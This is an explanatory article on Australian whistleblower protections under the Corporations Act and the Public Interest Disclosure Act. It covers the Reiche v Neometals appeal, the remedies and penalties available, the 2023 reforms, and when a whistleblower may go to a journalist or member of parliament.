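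Neometals was already planning a restructure. Early on 9 July, Di Virgilio had circulated a plan under which Reiche's job might be cut, and the judge found that she and Kelsall had decided to recommend cutting it before Kelsall knew of the letter. The board approved the plan on 21 August. Reiche's lawyers emailed the letter to the directors the same day, but the judge accepted that no director knew of it until after the meeting.

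The board had expected to put Reiche on "gardening leave" for his two-month notice period, keeping him employed but away from work. The company tried to consult him about the restructure, but he took no part, apparently because he was ill. On 4 September Reed dismissed him with immediate effect, on Di Virgilio's recommendation.

Reiche, a German citizen whose visa was at risk, sued nine days later and asked for his job back, so the court expedited the case. An eight-day trial began in November, and Justice Feutrill dismissed the claim on 28 February 2025.

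Neometals had admitted that the redundancy and the immediate dismissal were detriments, so it had to disprove the rest of the claim. Because a company can hold a belief only through its people, the judge looked at each director who had voted for the restructure. The judge also looked at the executives who had prepared the board papers, since their motives could have shaped the decision.

The judge accepted that the directors had not seen Reiche's presentations as protected reports. Reiche had not labelled them that way, and they dealt with commercial risks the directors already knew about. Reed testified that he thought Reiche was simply doing his job when he raised the copied filters. The judge called this evidence "somewhat self-serving" but found that it fitted the facts. According to HSF Kramer, the law firm that acted for Neometals, the judge also found that Reiche had no objectively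 reasonable grounds for his allegations by the time he wrote the July letter.

The redundancy was easier for Neometals to defend, because it was recommended before the letter and the directors who voted on it had not seen the letter. The immediate dismissal was harder to defend, because by September both Reed and Di Virgilio believed that Reiche had made, or might have made, a protected report. The company therefore had to disprove the link between that belief and the dismissal. The judge accepted Reed and Di Virgilio's explanation that Reiche's job no longer existed, that nobody had agreed on another role for him, and that he had stopped engaging with the company.

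He also read "part of the reason" narrowly. He held that a manager may know about a report and even take it into account without being liable, unless the belief was a "substantial and operative" factor in the decision. Those words are not in the Act; he drew them from employment law, which has a similar rule about an employer's reasons. Reiche challenged this reading too, but the Full Court rejected all 15 of his grounds of appeal.

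### What a decision-maker must believe

The main argument on appeal was about the second element. Section 1317AD refers to a belief or suspicion about a disclosure "that qualifies for protection", which could mean at least three things. On the strictest reading, the manager must realise that the law protects the report. Reiche argued for the loosest, under which the manager need only know or suspect that there is a report, and the court decides whether it qualifies.

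On 4 May 2026 Justice Snaden and two colleagues held that a manager must believe or suspect the facts that bring a report within whistleblower law, but need not know the law itself. Those facts are that someone has reported or might report, that the subject is misconduct, an improper state of affairs or another disclosable matter, and that the person has reasonable grounds. Justice Raper, one of the three judges, had taken the same view in *Jackson v Heart Research Institute* in 2025.

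An employer can therefore escape liability by proving any one of three things about the person who made the decision:

- They did not believe or suspect that anyone had made or might make a report.
- They knew or suspected that there was a report, but did not think it was about wrongdoing of the relevant kind.
- They knew or suspected that there was a report about such wrongdoing, but did not believe or suspect that the reporter had reasonable grounds for it.

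Suppose a clerk tells a director that her company is faking its fire drills, and a site manager then sacks her. The manager's ignorance of the Corporations Act is no defence. The company does have a defence if it can prove that the manager did not know she had spoken to anyone, or thought she was complaining about the noise. The most troubling defence is that the manager thought she had made it all up, because this may succeed even if the manager was wrong.

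The Full Court expressly accepted this consequence and corrected a remark in *Mount*, where Justice Katzmann had said that the employer must prove that the whistleblower lacked reasonable grounds. In the Full Court's view, the employer has to prove only what its own people believed about those grounds. But the court noted that an employer might struggle to prove this if the whistleblower did have reasonable grounds, and that the more obviously a report alleges misconduct, the harder it is for the employer to deny having understood it.

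Reiche objected that the middle reading could make an employer liable over a report that did not qualify. The judges agreed that it could, but said Parliament had chosen this by basing the section on belief and suspicion. The 2019 reforms were meant to catch retaliation based on "the perception of involvement in whistleblowing". The ruling therefore protects some people whose reports fail the statutory test, if the employer thought they met it, and excludes some people whose reports do meet it.

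The second group has more reason to worry. Accused executives often convince themselves that their accuser is confused or malicious, and sincerely believing this is now a defence. But the executive must prove that they did not even suspect the whistleblower might have a point, which is difficult for someone who ordered an investigation or called a lawyer. Whistleblowers can make the second and third defences much harder to argue by putting the report in writing, saying that it is a whistleblower report, and setting out their grounds, though the Act requires none of this.

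Reiche then applied to the High Court for special leave, the permission needed for a further appeal. Lawyerly reports that the High Court has declined an application about whether whistleblower protection requires a subjective belief that misconduct has been disclosed. This is almost certainly Reiche's application, and the refusal seems to date from October 2026. The refusal leaves the Full Court's reading in place, and single judges of the Federal Court must follow it, but it does not mean that the High Court agrees with the Full Court's reasoning.

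### What a successful claimant can get

The remedies in section 1317AE are wide, and the Act sets no cap on compensation. A court can order:

- compensation for loss, damage or injury, from the person responsible, their employer or both
- an injunction to prevent or stop the retaliation, or to undo its effects
- an apology
- reinstatement in the same job or a comparable one
- exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer instead of making up for a loss
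- any other order that the court thinks appropriate.

A court can order an employer to pay for a manager's retaliation against a whistleblower. In deciding whether to do so, the court can consider whether the employer took reasonable precautions against retaliation and followed its own whistleblower policy.

Under section 1317AH, a court can order a claimant to pay the other side's legal costs only if the claimant sued vexatiously or without reasonable cause, or caused those costs by acting unreasonably.

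Reiche lost part of that protection. According to Sprintlaw, a law firm, the court ordered him in December 2025 to pay 60% of Neometals' costs from 3 November 2024, the day before the trial opened. Most of the expense in such a case falls at trial, so the exceptions can remove the protection when it matters most. In *Reiche v Neometals Ltd (No 4)*, Justice Wheatley (2026) suspended the costs order in January while Reiche's appeals were pending. Even a claimant who keeps the full protection of section 1317AH has to fund their own lawyers.

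### Penalties and the TerraCom case

Retaliating against a whistleblower and revealing a whistleblower's identity are crimes, and each can also lead to a civil penalty, which is a fine that a court imposes without a criminal conviction. Under the corporate regime, only ASIC can ask a court for a civil penalty. The Act sets most maximum fines in "penalty units", whose value rises with inflation.

| Type of case | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
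|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution for retaliation | Two years in prison, a fine of 240 units ($79,200), or both | 2,400 units ($792,000) |
| Criminal prosecution for revealing identity | Six months in prison, a fine of 60 units ($19,800), or both | 600 units ($198,000) |
| Civil penalty for either | 5,000 units ($1.65 million) or three times the benefit gained, whichever is greater | The greatest of 50,000 units ($16.5 million), three times the benefit gained, or 10% of annual turnover up to 2.5 million units ($825 million) |

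The dollar figures use the $330 penalty unit, which applies to conduct between 7 November 2024 and 30 June 2026. The unit was due to rise on 1 July 2026, so the maximum penalties for later conduct are somewhat higher.

The reversed burden of proof helps only people who seek a remedy for themselves. ASIC must prove the retaliator's belief and motive on the balance of probabilities, and a prosecutor must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. Both therefore have a harder task than whistleblowers on the points where Reiche lost.

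ASIC won its first retaliation case in 2025, against TerraCom, a listed coal company. Justin Williams, a former manager there, had alleged that the company was involved in falsifying certificates of coal quality. In early 2020, TerraCom rejected the allegations in statements to the stock exchange and an open letter in national newspapers, citing an independent investigation. ASIC sued in 2023. The Federal Court found that TerraCom's public statements had harmed Williams, in breach of the ban on retaliation, and ordered the company to pay a penalty of $7.5 million.

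The first penalty took so long partly because civil penalties for retaliation have existed only since July 2019. TerraCom's conduct came within the first year of the new law, and the litigation then took more than two years. Motive was much easier to prove than in a typical dismissal, because TerraCom's public letter rebutting the whistleblower's allegations was plainly a response to them. A company that dismisses someone can usually offer another explanation, such as a restructure or poor performance.

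The case also shows that an employer can retaliate against someone who no longer works for it. Companies can still deny an allegation in public, but a denial that damages the whistleblower can now lead to a penalty of millions of dollars. The penalty goes to the Commonwealth, so a whistleblower who wants compensation still has to sue or reach a settlement.

### Keeping the whistleblower's identity secret

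Retaliation is much less likely if nobody knows who made the report. The Act bans people from revealing a whistleblower's identity, or information likely to lead to it, if they learned it because of the report. They may give the name to ASIC, APRA or the Australian Federal Police, to a lawyer for advice about the whistleblower provisions, or to anyone else if the whistleblower consents. Nobody has to reveal the name in court unless the whistleblower provisions make this necessary or the court thinks justice requires it.

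The exception for investigations is narrower than many managers expect, because it covers the substance of a report but never the name itself.

Employers complain that this makes reports hard to investigate. An investigator may need to know where the whistleblower was standing, which files they had opened, or whether they have a long-running quarrel with the accused. A company also cannot easily protect a whistleblower whose manager does not know they need protection. For these reasons, the AICD has asked for a power to refer reports within a company.

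Neometals illustrates the problem. Although Kelsall put his questions to Di Virgilio in hypothetical terms, she worked out within weeks that the whistleblower was Reiche. By then she was preparing the board paper that listed his job for removal. The directors did not know about the letter, so they had no reason to question the timing. Secrecy may have spared Reiche a hostile decision, but it also gave the company a complete answer to the claim that the redundancy was retaliation, because the directors could not have voted to punish him for a report they had never heard of.

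The whistleblower's interest in secrecy is still the stronger one. Secrecy can't be restored once a name has spread through an office, and the legal remedy is slow. Reiche's case lasted about two years from his dismissal to the High Court's refusal, and he won nothing. Consent also resolves much of the employers' complaint. A company can ask the whistleblower whether a named investigator may know who they are, and a person who wants the problem fixed will often agree. The company can ask even an anonymous whistleblower if it uses a hotline that can pass messages back.

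If Parliament relaxes the rule, the safest version would let the recipient give the whistleblower's name to specified investigators and would bar those investigators from any decision about the whistleblower's job. Anyone told the name would also find it harder to deny later that they suspected who the whistleblower was.

*Queensland Supreme Court rejects whistleblower’s bid to strip Shell’s legal privilege* (Australasian Lawyer, November 2026) reported a ruling that the law before 2019 allowed companies to reveal a whistleblower's identity to their lawyers. The present Act expressly permits this, but only for advice or representation about the whistleblower provisions. A company that needs advice on the alleged wrongdoing itself, such as a suspected bribe, would be wise to leave out the whistleblower's name or ask for consent.

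### The duty to have a policy

Since 1 January 2020, public companies, large proprietary companies and the corporate trustees of most superannuation funds have had to keep a whistleblower policy and make it available to their officers and employees. A proprietary company (one that cannot offer its shares to the public) is large if it meets two of three tests: annual revenue of at least $50 million, gross assets of at least $25 million, and at least 100 employees. ASIC has exempted not-for-profit public companies with annual revenue below $1 million.

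The policy must explain the legal protections, who can receive a report and how to make one. It must also set out how the company will support whistleblowers, investigate their reports and ensure fair treatment of employees named in them. Failure to have a policy is a strict liability offence, so ASIC need not prove that the company meant to break the law. ASIC reviewed a sample of policies in the first years of the duty and found that most did not fully comply.

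A company policy that defines reportable conduct more narrowly than the Act does can do more harm than an incomplete one, because managers may later find it easier to persuade a court that they did not recognise a protected report. In deciding what the directors of Neometals had believed, Justice Feutrill considered whether Reiche's concerns readily fell within the company's definition of "inappropriate conduct", and found that they did not.

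## Public-sector reports under the Public Interest Disclosure Act

The PID Act usually requires a federal agency that receives a whistleblower's report to investigate it by a deadline and tell the whistleblower what it found, whereas the Corporations Act places no express duty on companies to investigate. But the PID Act's procedure is far more elaborate, and the agency that investigates is often the one whose conduct is in question.

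### Who counts as a public official

Section 69 of the Act lists who counts as a public official. The list includes public servants and the heads of their departments, members of the Defence Force and the federal police, staff of the parliamentary departments, directors of Commonwealth companies and holders of most offices created by federal law. It also includes most people who exercise a power under a federal law, even if the government does not employ them.

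The definition of a public official extends well into the private sector. If a department hires a company to run its payroll, and that company pays a second firm to host the data, a technician who maintains the payroll servers at the second firm is a public official, because the Act covers both contractors' and subcontractors' staff. But the Act excludes most grants from its definition of a contract. If two charities ran identical shelters with federal money, one under a contract and the other under a grant, only the staff of the first might be able to use the Act.

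Every official "belongs" to an agency and can report there, among other places. A contractor's staff normally belong to the agency that benefits most from their work.

### What an official can report

The Act's term for reportable wrongdoing is "disclosable conduct". An agency can engage in it, and so can a public official in connection with their position, or a contractor in connection with winning or carrying out a federal contract. The main kinds are:

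- a breach of any federal, state or territory law, and of some foreign laws
- corruption, or perverting the course of justice
- maladministration, which includes conduct that is negligent, unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly motivated
- abuse of public trust or of an official position
- fabrication, plagiarism or other misconduct in scientific research, analysis or advice
- waste of public money or property
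- conduct that unreasonably endangers someone's health or safety, or unreasonably increases the risk of such danger
- conduct that endangers the environment or increases the risk of danger to it
- conduct that could justify dismissing an official.

This list is wider than the one for companies. Breaches of state law count, and a breach need not carry a possible prison term. An official can also report something lawful but negligent without arguing over what "improper state of affairs" means. The environmental category is especially broad because it lacks the word "unreasonably", which limits the health and safety category.

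The information must tend to show disclosable conduct, or the person must reasonably believe that it does. A report that does tend to show such conduct can therefore qualify even if the person had poor reasons for believing so.

An internal report does not qualify for protection if the official makes it in the course of their ordinary functions. This could exclude reports by people whose job is to find problems. For example, an internal auditor who records a suspicious payment in a routine audit has not made a protected report. If their manager then suppresses the audit, the auditor would be wise to report the suppression separately and make clear that this report is not part of the audit. In the meantime, the ban on reprisals may still help the auditor, since it also covers people who "could make" a protected report.

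### From a conversation to a finding

An informal conversation with a supervisor may be a protected report under the Act, because people can report orally and need not mention the Act. For example, an inspector at the federal agriculture department might tell her supervisor that a colleague is signing export certificates for meat that nobody has checked. In a company, an ordinary supervisor would usually not be an eligible recipient.

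If the supervisor has reasonable grounds to think that what the inspector told him could concern disclosable conduct, he must explain to her how the Act works and what protection it gives her. He must also pass the information to an authorised officer as soon as reasonably practicable. The inspector could instead have gone straight to an authorised officer, or to the Ombudsman if she reasonably believed that the Ombudsman should investigate. She could also have reported anonymously.

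The authorised officer then allocates the report, which means deciding which agency should handle it, and must try to do so within 14 days. The report will probably stay in the department, but the officer can send it to another agency in the same minister's portfolio if that agency is better placed to handle it and agrees to take it. The officer can decline to allocate a report only if there is no reasonable basis for treating it as an internal disclosure, or if it would be more suitably investigated under another law or power. In the second case, the officer must take reasonable steps to refer the matter for that investigation. The inspector should receive written notice of the decision, and the officer can name her in the notice to the agency only if she consents.

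Once the report is allocated to the department, its secretary must investigate, but may refuse on several grounds, including that the report is frivolous, does not concern serious wrongdoing, or covers conduct that someone has already investigated. The secretary can also refuse if the reporter's anonymity makes an investigation impracticable, so the inspector risks a refusal if she withholds her name. The secretary must give the inspector reasons for refusing, but can remove classified and other exempt material from them.

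Under the Act, the secretary largely decides how to investigate but must follow standards set by the Ombudsman. Other officials must do their best to help. An investigator who finds evidence of an offence punishable by at least two years in prison must generally give it to the police, unless the agency can investigate the offence properly itself or the NACC already knows about the matter.

The investigation must finish within 90 days of allocation, so the inspector might expect an answer about three and a half months after that coffee. She may wait much longer, because the Ombudsman can extend the deadline repeatedly and by any period, either on its own initiative or at the request of the department or the inspector. A late investigation is still valid, but a missed deadline can allow an official to take the matter outside government under strict conditions.

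At the end of the investigation, the secretary must write a report that sets out the findings, any action taken or recommended, and any claims of reprisal with the department's response to them. The inspector should get a copy within a reasonable time. The secretary can delete material from that copy if it would identify people, is classified or would be exempt under freedom of information law, so the inspector may see little of the evidence. The secretary must also ensure that the department acts on the recommendations.

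### The Ombudsman and the Inspector-General

Agencies notify the Ombudsman when they allocate a report, decline to allocate or investigate it, or finish an investigation. The inspector can complain to the Ombudsman about delay or poor handling. The Ombudsman can then review what the department did, obtain documents, and recommend that the department investigate again or pass the matter to another agency.

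But the secretary may respond to a recommendation "as the principal officer thinks fit". The only firm obligation is to tell the Ombudsman in writing what the department will do, or why it will do nothing. Having to give reasons to an outside body may well make a secretary behave better, but the Ombudsman cannot force a second investigation by recommending one.

The IGIS has the same role for the intelligence agencies. Its role expanded on 4 June 2026, when the main changes in the Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (2025) took effect. The IGIS now oversees reports about all the work of the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, previously only its intelligence functions. It also covers the intelligence work of AUSTRAC, the agency that tracks money laundering, and of the Department of Home Affairs, as regulations define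 it. The IGIS and the Ombudsman still share oversight of reports about the federal police, with the IGIS responsible for intelligence and the Ombudsman for the rest.

### What the Act leaves out

**Government policy.** An official cannot use the Act to report a policy, a minister's action or a spending priority merely because they disagree with it. A health department analyst who believes that cutting a cancer-screening programme will lead to deaths cannot report the cut under the Act, however good the evidence. The analyst could report a manager who altered their modelling to make the cut look harmless, because the Act lists misconduct in scientific analysis as disclosable conduct. The exclusion covers conduct that relates "only" to the policy or decision, so wrongdoing by the officials who prepare or carry it out remains reportable.

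**Ministers and members of parliament.** If a minister steers a grant to a friend's company, the minister's part is not disclosable conduct, because members of parliament are not public officials. An official can report a public servant who rewrote the assessment scores so that the friend would win. The better route for reporting the minister is the NACC, which can investigate members of parliament. The NACC's own Act gives immunity to anyone who provides the commission with information about a corruption issue, according to Prest's *Public Interest Disclosure Amendment (Review) Bill 2022*, the Parliamentary Library's guide to the bill behind the 2023 changes.

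Ministers' political staff were also outside the Act in August 2023, and could not be the subject of a report either. Prest notes that the Australian Human Rights Commission had suggested letting them report. That would have been sensible, since an adviser is often the only other person with the minister.

**Judges and courts.** Nothing a judge does is disclosable conduct, even taking a bribe. The Act covers other conduct at a court only if it is administrative and unrelated to managing or hearing cases. A court employee can therefore report that a registry manager gave the cleaning contract to his brother. If the same manager delayed a hearing to help his brother, the Act would not cover the report, although that abuse is arguably worse. The usual justification is that judges must be independent of the government, which would be hard to reconcile with an agency head investigating a judge.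 That justification is weaker when applied to everything a registry does with its case list.

An intelligence agency's conduct is not disclosable under the Act if it is part of the "proper performance" of the agency's functions. An analyst who objects on principle to lawful surveillance of a foreign diplomat therefore cannot report it under the Act, but can report a colleague who reads an ex-wife's messages, because no agency's proper functions include that. The Act's wording suggests that an analyst who reasonably but wrongly believes a secret programme is illegal is still protected, but someone who can see only part of the programme may struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

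The analyst can report to the agency or to the IGIS. If the analyst tells the agency that the matter is urgent, the authorised officer must notify the IGIS within one business day. But the Act does not protect an analyst who gives intelligence information to a private lawyer, or to the press even in an emergency. The restriction on lawyers seems especially harsh, because intelligence officials face the most serious secrecy offences and most need advice.

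Under the 2025 amendments, the Criminal Intelligence Commission's information does not automatically count as intelligence information, unlike that of the other intelligence agencies. An official can still make an outside disclosure about it if the other conditions are met. However, the "proper performance" rule now applies to the commission as well. Its staff can report slightly less than before, although their outside overseer is more powerful.

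### The Moss Review

The Act required a review after two years. The resulting *Review of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013* (Moss, 2016) drew on 46 submissions and an online survey. Moss, a former head of the federal law enforcement integrity commission, wrote that the experience of whistleblowers under the Act was "not a happy one". Few felt their agency had supported them, and many reported reprisals. Agencies were also unhappy, and most told Moss that the bulk of the reports they received were about employment grievances, for which the Act's procedures were a poor fit.

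Moss concluded that the Act had exposed only a limited amount of fraud and corruption. He blamed the breadth of disclosable conduct and said the Act worked poorly alongside other kinds of investigation, partly because secrecy offences stopped agencies from sharing what they knew. He also thought detailed procedural rules encouraged agencies to treat reports as legal problems, when the aim was to make reporting an ordinary part of the job.

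He made 33 recommendations. The government of the day did not reply until December 2020, when the Attorney-General's Department published its *Government Response to the Review of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013* (2020). A new government introduced a bill in November 2022. The changes took effect on 1 July 2023, the day the NACC opened and almost seven years after the review.

### What changed in 2023

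The most disputed change removed "personal work-related conduct" from the Act's coverage. This is conduct by one official towards another that affects the second official personally and concerns their job, such as bullying, a refused promotion or disciplinary action. It is still reportable if it amounts to a reprisal, is serious enough to undermine public confidence in an agency, or has other significant implications for an agency. The amending Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) also narrowed the category of conduct that could lead to discipline, which now covers only conduct that could lead to dismissal.

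The parliamentary joint committee had asked for the exception for reprisals in 2017, in the *Consistency of whistleblower protections* chapter of its report. According to Prest, critics of the bill argued that the exclusion went further than Moss had recommended. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that it would exclude complaints that mixed employment matters with other wrongdoing. The Act as passed addresses that objection, at least in its wording, because a report of disclosable conduct keeps its protection even if it also contains a workplace complaint.

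The exclusion is still broader than the one for companies in the Corporations Act, which applies to grievances about the reporter's own employment. The PID Act excludes personal work-related conduct no matter who reports it. A clerk who sees a team leader harassing a junior colleague, and reports it out of concern for the colleague, may therefore have no protection under the Act. Personal work-related conduct stays excluded even if it breaks the law. Other laws deal with harassment and bullying, and may well deal with them better, but the clerk has to know in advance which law applies.

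**Retaliation.** The old Act's examples of detriment, as Prest lists them, all concerned a person's job. They now include the personal and financial harms that the corporate regime covers. The Attorney-General's Department also noted that the scheme had been extended to people who "could make" a report.

Winning compensation may still be harder than it is for a company whistleblower. Unlike the corporate regime, the PID Act's sections on remedies do not shift the burden of proof to the employer. They also prevent a court from making an agency pay for an official's reprisal if the agency proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. In a company case, the court need only take precautions into account. An employee can instead sue under the Fair Work Act, the general employment law, which presumes that the employer acted for an unlawful reason unless the employer proves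 otherwise. The employee cannot pursue both claims over the same conduct.

Witnesses who give relevant information to an investigation now have immunity much like the reporter's, unless they knowingly lie or break certain court orders or similar restrictions on publication. This is probably important, because investigations often depend on colleagues who would rather not be involved.

**Sharing and referral.** Parliament repealed the general secrecy offence but kept the offence of revealing who made a report. It also gave agencies clearer powers to share information and required them to take reasonable steps to refer matters that another body should handle. In the meat inspector's case, the department can now more easily send an allegation to the body best able to test it.

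**Duties on agencies.** The head of an agency must take reasonable steps to support people who report, protect its officials from reprisals, and train staff and supervisors. The Act sets no separate penalty for breaching these duties. A person whose agency neglects these duties can complain to the Ombudsman or cite the neglect when suing over a reprisal.

An official who reports disclosable conduct to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) is now protected by both the PID Act and the NACC's own Act. Agency staff who come across certain corruption issues while handling a report must refer them to the NACC. The agency can continue its own investigation unless the NACC orders it to stop. After such an order, the 90 days for the investigation run from the day the agency head learns that the order no longer applies. Referral gives the most serious allegations a route to an investigator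 outside the agency, but only if they involve corruption, so a report of a negligent safety failure would normally stay with the agency.

### What Parliament left undone

The Attorney-General's Department counts 21 of Moss's 33 recommendations as implemented. The table compares his main recommendations with the Act as it stood in August 2023.

| Moss's recommendation | The Act after the amendments |
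|---|---|
| Exclude personal employment grievances unless they are systemic or involve reprisal | Adopted, with differently worded exceptions |
| Limit disciplinary matters to those that could lead to dismissal | Adopted |
| Protect witnesses | Adopted |
| Repeal the general secrecy offence but keep the one on identity | Adopted |
| Strengthen the Ombudsman and the IGIS | Adopted, but their recommendations do not bind agencies |
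| Keep the existing treatment of intelligence information | Kept |
| Let people seek help from unions and other support services as well as lawyers | The protected category for seeking advice still covers only lawyers |
| Name more investigative agencies | Not in the Act, though rules can add them |
| Require procedural fairness expressly | No express requirement in the sections on investigations |
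| Allow outside disclosure if nobody passes on or allocates a report | Not adopted |
| Redraft the procedures around broad principles | Not adopted |

The missing ground for outside disclosure could leave a person unable to take a report outside. The 90 days start when an authorised officer allocates the report. If the meat inspector's supervisor forgets their conversation or ignores it, nobody allocates the report and the 90 days never start. She then has no missed deadline or inadequate investigation to justify going outside. She can complain to the Ombudsman or report again to someone else, as a well-advised person would. But Moss had identified the problem in 2016, and his solution would have added only one ground to an existing list.

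### Agencies investigating themselves

The main criticism of the Act is that it relies on agencies to judge themselves. Starting inside the agency can be reasonable, because the department knows how its certificates work and can suspend the colleague the next day, while an outside body would need weeks to learn the system. According to Prest, Mark Dreyfus, who introduced both the original Act and the 2023 amendments as Attorney-General, argued in 2013 that people would have no incentive to go public if a scheme reliably fixed problems.

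That argument works for misconduct by a junior inspector, but it is weak when the report concerns the secretary or a programme on which the secretary's reputation depends. The sections on investigations do not disqualify an agency head who has a personal interest in the outcome, although the Ombudsman's standards can deal with conflicts of interest. Someone making such a report can go to the Ombudsman instead, but the Ombudsman's office can allocate the report back to the agency after consulting it, even without the agency's consent.

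The second complaint is that the Act is complex. In 2019 Justice Griffiths of the Federal Court called it "technical, obtuse and intractable" and largely impenetrable even for lawyers, in a case that an employee of the Department of Parliamentary Services lost. The 2023 amendments did not shorten it, and Prest describes the drafting on personal conduct as convoluted, with three exclusions from an exemption.

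For a simple internal report, the complexity may matter less than this suggests. The meat inspector needed to know almost nothing, because her supervisor had the duty to explain the Act and pass on the information. The difficulty comes when a supervisor fails to do this, when a complaint is partly about the reporter's own treatment, or when someone is considering making an external disclosure. A mistake is also most likely to leave a person unprotected in these cases.

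The government defends the scheme by saying that the 2023 changes improved it immediately. The Attorney-General's Department said they widened protection, strengthened oversight, focused the Act on serious wrongdoing and made it easier for agencies to administer. The new protections for witnesses and duties on supervisors do improve the law. But the department made its statement at the time of the changes, so it is evidence of what the government expected rather than of how agencies have behaved since. Making the Act easier for agencies to administer also does not necessarily make it easier for people to report wrongdoing to them.

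While promoting the bill, Dreyfus said the Act needed "significant reform" and promised a second stage that would redraft the Act and consider an independent whistleblower authority. The government published a draft bill in 2025. The 2023 amendments provided for another review of the Act, due in mid-2028, five years after they took effect.

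## When a whistleblower may go to a journalist or member of parliament

Both the corporate regime and the PID Act sometimes protect people who take their information outside official channels, but they treat this as a last resort. *In the Public Interest* (Ananian-Welsh, Cronin and Greste, 2021) cites research that found only 1% of whistleblowers go directly to a journalist, a media organisation or a public website.

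Each law has one route for wrongdoing that the authorities have failed to deal with and another for emergencies.

| | Corporate regime: public interest disclosure | Corporate regime: emergency disclosure | PID Act: external disclosure | PID Act: emergency disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may receive it** | A journalist, or a federal, state or territory member of parliament | The same | Anyone except a foreign public official | The same |
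| **What must come first** | A protected report to ASIC or APRA, a 90-day wait and then written notice | A protected report to ASIC or APRA and then written notice | An internal report, followed by a late or inadequate investigation or an inadequate response | An internal report and a finished investigation, unless exceptional circumstances justify going sooner |
| **How much the person may reveal** | What the recipient needs to know about the wrongdoing | What the recipient needs to know about the danger | What is reasonably necessary to identify the wrongdoing | What is necessary to alert the recipient to the danger |
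| **Intelligence information** | No specific bar | No specific bar | Barred, along with anything about an intelligence agency's conduct | Barred |

### The two routes for company insiders

Under section 1317AAD of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII), the 90 days start only when a person makes a protected report to ASIC or APRA. The Act also protects a report to a director, but that report does not start the 90 days, however long the company ignores it.

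Once the 90 days have passed, the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that telling a journalist or member of parliament would be in the public interest. They must also have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting, or has acted, on the problem. A flowchart from the Human Rights Law Centre (2025) puts this second condition more strictly, as a reasonable belief that no action will be taken. The Act's condition is easier to meet, because someone who has heard nothing will usually have no grounds to believe that anyone is acting. But the Act has no test of whether the action is adequate, so a person who knows that the company has made a weak attempt to fix the problem may be unable to use this route.

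The person must then write to the regulator, identifying the earlier report and saying that they intend to make a public interest disclosure. The Act sets no waiting period after this notice. According to ASIC's *Whistleblower rights and protections*, ASIC generally does not reply unless the disclosure could affect action it is pursuing.

The emergency route does not require the 90-day wait or the public interest test, but it still requires the earlier report and the notice. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a "substantial and imminent danger" to someone's health or safety or to the natural environment. Financial harm does not qualify, so an accountant who learns that an investment fund will collapse next week must wait the full 90 days, by which time the investors' money will be gone.

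The definition of a journalist covers someone who works professionally for a newspaper, a magazine, or a radio or television service. It also covers those at a similar online service, but only if the service operates commercially or belongs to a national broadcaster such as the ABC. A reporter for a volunteer-run news site may not qualify. Telling a union or campaign group, or posting the information on social media, does not count as telling a journalist.

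The limit on how much a person may reveal could be the hardest condition to apply. Journalists usually want documents before they publish, partly because they risk being sued for defamation. The Act lets a person reveal only what is necessary to "inform" the journalist of the wrongdoing, which may be less than the journalist needs to prove it.

### The two routes for federal officials

An official has a wider choice of recipients and does not have to give notice. But the official may disclose externally only if something has gone wrong with an investigation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Agency Guide to the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013* (2026) lists examples of inadequate investigations, including those in which the investigator was biased, ignored important evidence that was easy to get, or reached unreasonable findings. The agency's response may be inadequate if the investigator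 recommended action and the agency has no plans to take any. However, the official cannot call a response inadequate to the extent that it consists of a minister's action.

If an agency refuses to investigate at all, the official cannot use the external route. The Commonwealth Ombudsman states this expressly and suggests a complaint to its own office instead. This restriction is hard to defend, because a company whistleblower can go to the press when ASIC does nothing. An official also cannot rely on the 90-day limit when the Ombudsman investigates under its own Act, because the limit applies only to investigations under the PID Act.

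The external disclosure must also not be "on balance, contrary to the public interest". The Act lists factors to weigh. Factors in favour of disclosure include how serious the wrongdoing is and how far the disclosure would expose a failure to deal with it. Factors against include risks to national security and to the administration of justice, and the confidentiality of Cabinet papers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman adds that who receives the disclosure is likely to matter. An official would therefore probably find it easier to justify telling a member of parliament than publishing the same facts online.

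An official can sometimes make an emergency disclosure without reporting to anyone first, but a company employee must already have reported to ASIC or APRA. The official needs exceptional circumstances to skip the internal report or to disclose externally before an investigation has finished. An investigation that is too slow for the danger might count as an exceptional circumstance.

Neither PID Act route allows an official to reveal intelligence information. This includes anything that came from an intelligence agency, even a summary in another department's files, and some of the Defence Department's own information. The bar applies even if the information is unclassified and its release would do no harm. It also covers "sensitive law enforcement information", whose release is reasonably likely to prejudice law enforcement. For external disclosures, the Act also excludes any conduct that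 relates to an intelligence agency. If a manager at a spy agency gave a cleaning contract to his brother, a colleague could not tell the press, even without revealing any secrets.

Section 1317AAD has no equivalent bar. But many employees of defence contractors are also bound by official secrecy laws, and they would be rash to assume that the corporate regime overrides those laws.

### A faulty heater, from first report to front page

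Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes electric heaters. In January 2026 she finds that a safety switch sometimes fails, which could start a fire.

| Date | What she does | Where protection could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Tells her team leader | A team leader cannot receive a protected report unless the company has authorised them |
| 19 January | Emails the test results to a director, who does not reply | The Act protects this report, but it does not start the 90 days |
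| 2 February | Considers telling the competition regulator, which also enforces product safety law | The corporate regime would not protect that report |
| 2 March | Reports to ASIC and keeps the reference number | If she copied in a journalist, the Act would not protect that copy |
| 20 April | Gets worse test results and sends them to ASIC | The new results have their own 90 days, which end on 19 July |
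| 1 June | Gives ASIC written notice, now that the first 90 days have ended | A notice sent during the 90 days would not count |
| 2 June | Talks to a reporter at a national newspaper | She could lose protection by revealing too much or by including the April results |

The employee goes to the newspaper 141 days after going to her team leader, and the first 49 days did not count towards the 90-day wait. She could have gone to ASIC on the first day, because the Act does not require anyone to report inside the company first, though many conscientious employees would still start with their boss.

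She also has to report to a regulator that is not responsible for heaters. ASIC encourages whistleblowers to contact another regulator directly if their report concerns that regulator's work. But the corporate regime would not protect an employee who followed that advice and sent confidential test results to the competition regulator.

The engineer could lose the public interest route in May if she learned that the company had begun a recall, because she would have grounds to believe that action was being taken. ASIC warns that it may be unable to tell her what other regulators are doing, so she may not know about a recall that is still being negotiated. A recall she did not know about would not block the route, because the test depends on what she has reasonable grounds to believe.

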